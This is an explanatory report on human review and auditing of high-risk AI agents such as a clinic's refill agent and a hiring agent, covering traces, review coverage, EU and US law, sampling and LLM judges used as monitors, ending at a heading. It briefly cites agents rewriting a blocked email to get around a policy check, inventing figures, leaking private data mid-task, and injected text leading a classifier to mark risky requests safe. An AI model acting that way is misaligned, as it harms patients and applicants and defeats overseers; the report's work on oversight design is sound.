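# Human review of high-risk AI agent workflows: coverage, audit readiness and data-access records

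## What are an agent's trace, a human review and an audit?

Human review of AI agents means having people check what an AI system does when it works largely on its own, such as when it renews a prescription or screens a job applicant. Review matters most in high-risk uses, where an error can seriously harm someone. In EU law, "high-risk" is also a legal category with its own duties. An organisation can keep records of what its agents did, have staff read some of those records, and let an outsider test whether staff did this as promised.

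An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and can act through software tools, whereas a chatbot stops after answering. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, looking at the result and adjusting until the task is finished or it needs something from a person. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and the systems it can reach, so a person who reviews a run is reviewing all of these together.

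The agent uses a tool by making a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to open a patient's record or send a prescription. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, separates tools that only read, which expose data to the agent, from tools that also write, which can change something outside the agent. The workflow is the whole sequence of agent steps, ordinary software steps and human steps that produces one decision or service.

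### A refill request as a trace

A trace is the time-ordered record of one agent run: its inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, and anything a person did along the way. Engineers also call it a transcript or a trajectory. Suppose a clinic lets an agent handle routine refills. The clinic and the patient are invented, and a real trace would be longer and uglier, but it would have this shape:

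| Time | Step | What the trace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Refill request | A patient asks through the clinic's app for 90 more tablets of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. |
| 09:14:05 | Record lookup (tool calls, read) | The medication list comes back with lisinopril and a statin. Recent documents come back too, among them a cardiologist's letter, three weeks old, that adds spironolactone, a diuretic. |
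| 09:14:11 | Interaction check (tool call, read) | The agent submits two drug names, lisinopril and the statin. The checker returns no serious interaction. |
| 09:14:15 | Decision (model output) | The agent writes that the request meets the clinic's refill rule and approves it. |
| 09:14:17 | Message to the pharmacy (tool call, write) | The prescription goes out and the pharmacy's system returns a confirmation. |

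The agent made a mistake between the second and third steps, when it left the new drug named in the cardiologist's letter out of the interaction check. Lisinopril and spironolactone together can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so a clinician would normally want a recent blood test before renewing. Someone who saw only the prescription would have no reason to object, because it has the right patient, the right drug and the usual dose. The mistake could be caught by reading the trace and comparing the letter with the drug names sent to the checker.

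A trace can be accurate in every entry and still not show what the run achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. An AI travel agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For the refill, the outcome is what the pharmacy has on file, and a reviewer has to look outside the trace to check it.

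A hiring run follows much the same steps. The agent reads an application, looks up the criteria for the job, scores the candidate and either adds them to the recruiter's shortlist or leaves them off. Errors are harder to notice, though, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and a single trace cannot show whether the agent treated similar applicants alike.

### Approval, later reading and audit

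In pre-action review, a person must approve the agent's decision before it takes effect. The clinic's physician would see the 09:14:15 decision, and the prescription would wait for her approval. In retrospective review, a person examines the decision after it has taken effect. The physician would open the trace on Friday, when the patient already has the tablets. An agent can also escalate a case, which means handing it to a person because a rule requires it, the agent decides to, or someone affected asks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how engineers build these systems, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers.

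People often call all of this "human in the loop", which obscures the differences. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a sharper definition from the researchers Baum and Laux. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without them, and on the loop if the process normally runs without them but they can stop or override it. By this definition, a physician who must sign every refill is in the loop even if she signs without reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third position, over the loop, for people who set objectives and look at aggregate results. They can monitor a large system but are late to notice harm to an individual.

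Reviewers can read records afterwards to check a single case or to look for a pattern across cases. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides one wrong output, while a clinical safety officer looks for a trend across many cases, which may lead the hospital to suspend the tool for some patients. At the clinic, one missed diuretic requires a phone call, but ten suggest that the agent never takes drug names from letters.

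What a reviewer sees matters as much as when they see it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a tool call. For example, "look up the record, check interactions, apply the refill rule" is a good plan, but a physician who approved it would have missed the mistake in the refill run. The same survey notes that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified of the action but cannot control it.

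Anthropic reports that when a task needs dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible as chains of actions grow longer. Organisations therefore have to choose which points need a person's approval and which runs a person will read later.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. The auditor may come from inside or outside the organisation but must be independent of the work being examined. The term is also used more loosely. IMDA describes agents whose actions people may audit "after the fact", which could mean only retrospective review as defined above. In the refill example, the reviewing physician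 judges whether a particular patient should have had a particular refill. The auditor checks whether the clinic has records showing that it followed its stated procedure for the whole period, such as having a physician read one refill in twenty within a week. IMDA also recommends regular audits of human approvals, because people who approve requests all day get tired and come to trust the machine.

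An auditor can only examine what the system recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log holds only the database query and the sent email, nobody can later tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a similar example of a hypothetical assistant that drafts visit notes for doctors. When follow-up of abnormal test results starts to get worse, the hospital's investigators need to know which version was running, who approved its wider use and how often doctors accepted drafts nearly unchanged. Those facts tend to be in vendor documents, configuration files and email threads. Audit readiness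 means having such evidence complete and reliable before anyone asks for it.

### How much gets logged, read and caught

Three measures describe how far a review system reaches, and organisations can easily quote one as if it were another. Logging coverage is the share of agent runs and steps that have a usable record. Review coverage is the share of runs or decisions that a person examines. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of errors in reviewed cases that the reviewer notices.

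Suppose that 40 of the clinic's 2,000 monthly refills contain an error like the missed diuretic. The clinic logs all 2,000, so its logging coverage is 100%. A physician reads 100 traces picked at random, so review coverage is 5%. On average, those 100 traces will include two of the 40 errors. If she notices half of the errors she sees, she catches one, or 2.5% of the total. Even if she noticed every error she saw, she would catch only 5% on average, and complete logging doesn't raise that figure because she can't catch errors in traces she doesn't read. The clinic could catch a larger share on average by picking suspicious runs for her to read, if it picked them well.

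The word "usable" in the first definition also matters. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that registers a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The call counts as covered, but nobody can reconstruct it. If the clinic's log had recorded "interaction check: passed" without the drug names, logging coverage would still have looked complete, but the only clue to the error would have been lost. Logs can also miss activity below the level of the tool call. *AgentSpy* (2026) observes that a trajectory holds only what the agent reports about itself, so when an agent runs a helper program, the files that program opens may not appear in the record. The AgentSpy tool monitors the operating system and network traffic instead.

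### Why agents are harder to review than predictions

Older medical and hiring software mostly gave one output per case, such as a risk score, so the person overseeing it had one thing to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

The number of steps is part of it. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and each took 27 tool calls on average, compared with a handful in the invented refill. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators who marked every error in agent traces needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace for a first pass, and about two hours including four rounds of verification. Those were research and coding tasks, and a clinic would not annotate so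 thoroughly, but even at half an hour each, the physician's 100 traces would take her 50 hours a month.

Reviewers also find it hard to agree on where a long trace went wrong. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), six annotators independently read 18 traces of models' written reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 43% of the time on which step first went wrong. The pilot was small, and its traces had none of the tool calls that clutter an agent's trace. Still, it suggests that "a person read the trace" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, at least when that person's job is to find the faulty step. Early faults also affect later steps. The refill agent left out one drug name, and the omission carried through to the check, the decision and the prescription.

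Some of what can go wrong never appears in the output. Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSCOPE*, gave seven models an assistant's job for a fictional user, with access to her email, calendar and files. In one scenario, the assistant only had to tell her manager that she was sick, but it also retrieved fertility appointments. Across 62 scenarios, between 24% and 40% of final messages leaked something inappropriate, depending on the model, while 82% to 94% of runs involved an inappropriate flow of data at some intermediate stage. A language model made those judgements, and cruder keyword matching gave lower figures for the intermediate stages (53% for one model where the judge found 82%), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large on either method. Similarly, the lookup in the refill run may have opened psychiatric notes that weren't needed for a blood-pressure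 refill, and the prescription would look the same.

Agents also act. A wrong risk score does harm when somebody relies on it, so that person has a chance to reconsider first, whereas the agent has already acted once it messages the pharmacy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person approves its output first, yet be unacceptable when it runs unattended.

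An agent can also act differently each time it gets the same request. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which complicates any audit that compares runs with a prescribed procedure. On the clinical tasks, the best of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three of three attempts. Newer models have come out since, so these rates have probably changed. The gap between the two rates matters for review because it means that a physician who reads one good refill has learned rather little about how the agent will handle the same request next time.

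The clinic with its 2,000 refills therefore needs to know which traces a person reads, what each trace records, and how much of this it can prove to someone who was not there.

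## What does the law require of human oversight and record-keeping?

EU law, mainly the 2024 AI Act, will require logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, including some clinical and hiring agents, but not before December 2027. It does not set a percentage of these agents' decisions that a person must review. Data protection law already applies, and under it the issue is whether a person really took part in a decision. In the United States, hiring law relies mainly on discrimination rules and bias audits, while the rules closest to the refill case cover clinical software and insurers' decisions.

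### Which clinical and hiring agents are high-risk?

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and the deployer, who uses it in its own work. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* defines two categories of high-risk system. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment.

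In May 2026 the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was open for comment until July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They classify a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters as high-risk even if the recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Tools that search job boards to produce a shortlist are also high-risk, as are tools that score applicants' written answers. The hiring agent in the running case scores candidates and decides who reaches the shortlist, so it is high-risk under these guidelines.

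Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk and performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment. The European Commission considers software exempt if it schedules interviews or checks whether a lawyer's bar membership number is genuine. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Data protection law defines profiling as automatically using personal data to evaluate things like someone's work performance or health, which includes scoring applicants. Providers who rely on the exemption must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Cooley, a law firm, notes that legislators rejected a proposal to drop the registration requirement.

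The European Commission's draft assesses linked components together when their joint output materially influences a decision, and it names agentic systems as an example. Under this approach, an employer could not avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent extract facts from CVs and another compare them with the job criteria. The interview scheduler could stay exempt if it is separable and feeds nothing into the selection.

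Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and treats oversight as a duty that follows from being high-risk. A person's role can still help show that the system's own task is only preparatory.

The refill agent is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's two-part test, it is high-risk if product law covers it and requires a third-party assessment. The EU's medical device regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as treatment. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls in class IIa or above, which requires an outside assessor. An agent that checks drug interactions and decides whether treatment continues would therefore probably be high-risk, whereas one that only moves refill requests into the physician's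 inbox is probably not a medical device. Annex III instead lists a few clinical uses, such as emergency patient triage.

The refill agent would be hard to exclude from the definition of a safety component, even if its vendor presented it as an efficiency feature of a larger medical product, because it can overlook a dangerous drug combination. The 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes AI used solely for efficiency, automation or convenience, but not systems whose failure would endanger health.

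### Who has to do what?

Four articles contain most of the duties on logs and oversight, and the 2026 amendment changed none of them.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
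| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires that the system be able to record events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, support monitoring of the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

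No such list exists for clinical or hiring agents. Article 12 doesn't mention the contents of tool calls, the documents an agent retrieved or the version of the model, though a regulator could reasonably object to a log that left out the drug names from the interaction check. It also doesn't require a record of everyone who opened a patient's file, which is a matter for privacy law.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

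Article 14 leaves the clinic a lot of choice in how it oversees the refill agent. The article mentions the power to override a decision, which a physician has when approving each refill, and the power to reverse one, which a physician who reads traces on Friday can do by phoning the patient. It does not specify whether review must happen before or after the agent acts. Retrospective review is hard to defend where harm comes quickly, because a stop button would halt the agent's next run but could not recall tablets a patient has already taken.

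Article 14's duty on automation bias does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A provider could try to satisfy it with a training module or an on-screen warning. A clinic could have trained staff and a working override, and its reviewers could still miss nearly every error.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The clinic could not give the job to a receptionist who lacks the authority to countermand a prescription. If the clinic has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the agent. Deployers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, but this duty covers only Annex III systems and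 would not apply to patients whose refill agent is high-risk as a medical device.

Articles 19 and 26 of the European Union's regulation require each party to keep only the logs under its own control, in most cases for at least six months. With an AI agent, the model may run on one company's servers, the interaction checker on another's and the patient record on the clinic's, so each party can keep its own logs without anyone holding the whole trace. The amended Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, and the article does not expressly require suppliers to keep logs that can be combined afterwards.

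A clinic can also become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission says that anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A clinic that configures a general office agent to renew prescriptions may therefore have to meet Articles 12 and 14 itself. The original supplier must then share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. If the supplier's marketing promotes the excluded use, the Commission does not accept an exclusion in the terms of service as enough to avoid classification.

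### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's regulation moved these dates from August 2026 and August 2027. That leaves about a year before the duties apply to the hiring agent and about twenty months before they apply to the refill agent.

Systems already in use before those dates may have longer. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment explains this rule using units of the same "type and model", which fits machines better than agents. An employer may replace the language model behind its screening agent every few months while keeping the same product name and screens. Neither the rule nor its explanation makes clear whether that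 is a significant design change, which could determine whether the Act covers an older agent.

Late standards were a main reason for the postponement. Cooley explains that the original timetable would have required companies to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which matters a great deal because the duties in Articles 12 and 14 are so general. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a single standard, prEN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which should eventually give more detail on oversight and logging.

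It is also uncertain how far the AI Act's duties will apply to medical devices. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that they will come on top of the existing device rules. But the amendment lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases. Those articles cover the provider's duties on logging and oversight but not the clinic's duties under Article 26, so the clinic would still have to staff the oversight and monitor the agent.

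### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Article 22 already applies, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, where a clinic would usually need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

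A signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities asked for oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, rather than a "token gesture". By this test, a physician who signs every refill without reading it has probably not taken part in the decision.

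In December 2023 the Court of Justice extended the protection of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored her creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank that formally decides often cannot explain the score, and the agency that can explain it would have no duty under Article 22.

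The SCHUFA ruling matters for hiring, where a vendor's agent often scores applicants and a recruiter formally chooses. Suppose 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 20 files at the top of the list. She may consider those 20 carefully, but the score determined the outcome for the other 380. Under the ruling's reasoning, the scoring itself could be the decision, and the vendor could be the one making it. The European Commission reasons similarly under the AI Act about background checks in which human review is formally part of the process but, in practice, the software's risk score heavily influences who advances.

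The Court did not define "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so it is unclear how the ruling applies when decision-makers follow a score less often. If a recruiter follows the agent's ranking 90% of the time, she may be deferring to it, or she may have read each file and agreed. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which, so to show real involvement, an employer needs evidence of what the recruiter looked at and what she did when she disagreed.

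In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new articles under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also made it easier to use solely automated decisions lawfully when they don't involve sensitive data such as health records, provided that people can learn about the decision, contest it and get a person to intervene.

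The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, written for the earlier law, describes a meaningful reviewer more fully. Such a reviewer weighs up the recommendation, looks at the available input data, considers other factors and has the authority to go against the system. In the refill case, this would mean opening the cardiologist's letter as well as reading the agent's summary. The guidance sets no minimum time per case or minimum rate of disagreement. Either would be easy to game, but without them an employer and a regulator can reach different conclusions about the same reviewer.

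### Clinicians' decisions in US law

US law also distinguishes software that advises a clinician from software that replaces one. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in guidance revised in January 2026. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let her independently review the basis for its recommendation so that she does not have to rely primarily on it. The FDA expects a plain account of the software's inputs, logic and known limitations. It does not think software for time-critical decisions allows independent review, because the clinician would have little time to check the recommendation.

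The FDA previously considered software that offered a single specific recommendation to fall outside the exclusion. Under the 2026 revision, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

If the refill agent only recommended a renewal, whether the exclusion applied would depend heavily on what the physician's screen showed. If it showed only "no serious interaction found", she could not check the basis for the recommendation. If it also showed the names of the drugs the agent compared and the recent letters, she could check it and might notice the missing diuretic. The exclusion doesn't fit an agent that sends the prescription itself, because that agent is no longer just supporting a professional's decision. Even for an advisory tool, the test is whether the clinician *can* review the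 basis, so a company can pass it even if its customers never do.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when reviewing whether treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. State regulators may inspect the tools. The law governs insurers' coverage decisions, so it does not apply to the clinic's refill agent.

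Requiring a doctor to make the decision does not guarantee that the doctor reads anything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 lists what a doctor must consider, which makes that practice hard to defend, but it sets no minimum review time, so an investigator would need records of what each doctor opened.

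### Does any law set a share of cases to review?

None of these laws sets a review percentage for clinical or hiring agents. Article 14 of the AI Act does set a level of review for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators were evidently willing to specify a level of review when they considered a use dangerous enough, but they left it open for everything else.

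Laws that require human involvement usually require it for every decision of a given kind, and reviewing a sample cannot meet that requirement. SB 1120 requires a professional to decide each denial. Article 22 of the GDPR protects each individual, so if the clinic's physician reviews one refill in twenty, the other nineteen patients have had a decision made without human involvement. Even the one review probably comes too late to count as involvement if the tablets have already gone out. The clinic might still run the agent lawfully with its patients' explicit consent, and the physician's Friday review would then be a quality check rather than the human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22.

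Under the AI Act, a review percentage could still become binding through the provider's instructions. The provider identifies the oversight measures that the deployer should carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for using the system. If the refill agent's provider specified that a clinician must read one renewal in ten within two days, the clinic would have to do so. If the provider wrote only "ensure appropriate human oversight", the clinic would have to choose the percentage and justify it.

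## Which traces should a person read, and when?

A single agent run can contain a harmless lookup and a dangerous prescription, so it makes more sense to choose a level of review for each action than for the whole agent. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends pausing an agent only where a person's judgement would change the outcome. Its baseline lets read-only operations run unattended, requires one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A clinic needs finer distinctions, because a wrong entry in a medication list is a small database change that can hurt a patient months later.

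### Scoping review action by action

The clinic should start by listing every action the agent's tool permissions allow, because an agent sold as "handling refills" may also be able to edit allergy records. For each action, the clinic rates how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely someone would be to notice it without a review. Safety engineers rate detection in a similar way in failure mode and effects analysis, which some hospitals use. An error nobody would ever see needs more review than one a patient would spot at once, even if both would do the same harm.

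These ratings help the clinic choose among four kinds of review. Pre-action review suits severe harm that nobody can reverse. In full retrospective review, a person reads every case after the action, which suits serious errors that staff can still correct the next day. Sampled review suits common actions with milder errors. In event-triggered review, a person reads a case because something happened, such as a complaint or an alert. The clinic then names a reviewer and a time limit. For the invented clinic, the result might look like this:

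| Action | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Review | Reviewer and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a visit note | Moderate | Yes, until the physician signs it | Often, as the physician saw the patient | Sampled, one in 20 | Second physician, within a week |
| Book a blood test | Low | Yes, by cancelling | Usually the patient or the lab | Event-triggered (complaints, duplicate tests), plus a small sample | Nurse, within two days |
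| Open a patient's record | Moderate (loss of privacy) | No | Rarely | Event-triggered (psychiatric notes opened for a refill), plus a sample | Privacy officer, within a week |
| Update the medication list | High but delayed | Yes, if the log keeps the old entry | Rarely | Full retrospective | Pharmacist, by the next working day |
| Send a prescription | High | Not once the patient takes the tablets | Sometimes the pharmacist | Pre-action | Physician, within four hours |

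The clinic also has to decide what happens when a time limit runs out. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. In medicine, blocking can also cause harm, for example when a patient runs out of blood-pressure tablets, so an unanswered refill request should go to another physician.

Two requests for the same action can carry different risks. AWS therefore classifies risk by combining fixed properties of the action with signals about the particular request, such as its timing or recent anomalies. It advises against letting a language model classify requests alone, because text in the documents it reads could lead it to mark a risky request as safe. The clinic could instead have the physician read the whole trace if any new document has arrived since the last renewal, and do a shorter check otherwise. That rule would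 have picked out the refill with the missed diuretic, because the cardiologist's letter was three weeks old. AWS also warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action.

Before they are under pressure to save time, teams should write down what will widen or narrow review. A new model, a new tool or a serious error in the sample might return an action to pre-action review. A set number of reviewed cases without a serious error might move it out again. Utah used phases of this kind for AI prescription renewals. AWS describes persistent grants, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching requests go through without further review. It recommends tying each grant to specific parameters and making it revocable. A physician could reasonably pre-approve one patient's unchanged dose for six months, but pre-approving "all renewals" would end oversight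 of the whole category.

### Whole case, single step or final output

Reviewers can read an agent's final output, its individual steps, or the whole case. Final outputs are quickest to read, but many faults don't show in them. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested this by planting six types of fault, four of which left the agent's reply identical to the reply from a clean run. A language model that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. A model instructed to check each step flagged all of the hidden faults and none of 100 clean runs.

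Agents with similar results can also differ greatly in how they reach them. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI systems doing scientific tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 84%, but Claude made about 30 times as many errors along the way. Someone who reviewed only the results would have missed this difference.

Reading single steps catches more, but each step can look fine on its own. In the refill run, for example, the interaction check worked correctly on the two names it received. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found the same difficulty in an ordering agent their company runs for a Singapore coffee brand. In one generated test conversation, a customer asks what is in her cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who reads only the last turn cannot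 check the cart against her allergy.

Whole-case review covers such connections but takes longest, and reviewers can miss small faults. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Human annotators had marked four faults: a malformed tool call, the invented figures, a poor search and wasteful repetition. An automated check of individual steps caught only the first two. A check of the whole trace caught everything except the malformed call. The clinic could therefore use software to check each tool call for format and missing fields, and ask the physician to look for contradictions between steps.

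### Why complaints and alerts are not enough

Complaints are a useful trigger for review, but they come only from people who notice a problem. A patient with high potassium, for example, may feel nothing for weeks. Harm is a poor trigger because many bad decisions turn out fine by luck. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which attackers changed the agents' decisions. The median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that investigated only losses would have missed many compromised decisions.

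Automated alerts can fail completely without anyone realising. In one batch of 100 test conversations with the coffee agent, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gate that never flags anything provides no information about the true error rate, which no statistical correction can recover without independent human review.

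A random sample covers the cases that no trigger selects. Suppose the clinic's alerts flag 100 of the 2,000 monthly refills, and those 100 contain 10 of the 40 errors. The physician reads all 100 and finds that 10% are wrong, but she can't reliably infer the error rate of the other 1,900 from that figure. Their error rate is only 1.6%, yet they contain three-quarters of the errors. A random sample of the unflagged refills would let the clinic estimate how much the alerts miss, although a precise estimate would take many traces. Software should draw the sample, because a busy physician who picks her own cases may prefer short ones.

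### Should a person review every high-risk action?

Some people want a person to review every high-risk action. Their best argument is that a sample can show how often the agent errs but does nothing for a patient whose dangerous refill nobody read. California's SB 1120 requires human review of insurers' denials, and the EU requires two people to check biometric matches. Zhang and colleagues also favour having people read every conversation as the main evidence of an agent's quality, but they read batches of test conversations, which is much easier than reading every live order.

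Critics of this approach reply that people who must approve everything stop reading. AWS says that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and it recommends saving reviewers' attention for risky decisions. It doesn't support its claim with measurements, though researchers have run experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors. The Cigna doctors' rejections are an extreme example of rubber-stamping. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds the problem of scale, since companies are preparing to deploy agents by the thousands.

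AWS also wants approval before high-risk actions, so the two sides disagree about how many actions should count as high-risk. The answer depends on staff time. The clinic's 2,000 monthly refills come to about 95 per working day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take a physician just over three hours a day, which is unpleasant but possible. *TRAIL* reports that its annotators needed half an hour for a first pass through a research trace. At that rate, reviewing every refill would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time physicians.

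The clinic should work out how long a proper check takes before it promises to check every refill. If it doesn't have enough time, it can restrict the agent to simpler refills or give it fewer. If it kept the volume and spent less time on each check, it could still report 100% review coverage, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors, and patients would be no safer than if the clinic openly checked only a sample.

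### Can a language model choose the traces?

Software could reduce how much people have to read by finding the traces most likely to contain errors. Organisations often use a second language model, known as a judge, for this. The judge receives some or all of a trace and a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "the agent checked every current drug". It returns a pass, a fail or a score for each criterion, usually with a reason. A rule then sends traces with a failure or a low score to a person.

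*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that how a judge is connected to the task affects its performance more than the choice of judge or its tuning. In the refill case, even a very capable judge could not find the missed diuretic if it saw only the prescription and the agent's explanation.

Some newer judges look for evidence themselves. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Sauron, which searches both the trace and the final state of the files and databases the agent worked on. Whenever Sauron makes a factual claim, a separate component fetches the cited source and checks the claim against it. In one example, an assistant had saved a report listing $1,147 of Amazon spending, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron compared the two figures, marked the criterion as failed, and cited both as evidence.

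On a test with planted faults, Sauron flagged 97% of faulty runs and 2% of clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 78 of the clinic's 2,000 refills, including 39 of the 40 that contain errors. A physician who notices half of the errors she sees would catch about 19 by reading those 78 traces, but only about one by reading 100 traces picked at random. The best rival judge in the test, which was given the full trace, flagged 84% of faulty runs and 13% of clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 289 refills, including 34 with errors.

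Those figures are probably too optimistic for a clinic. The test used a personal assistant's tasks, and the researchers chose which faults to plant. Scores are much lower on benchmarks built from agents' real errors, although most of those benchmarks involve a harder task, locating the error in the trace.

### How well models locate errors

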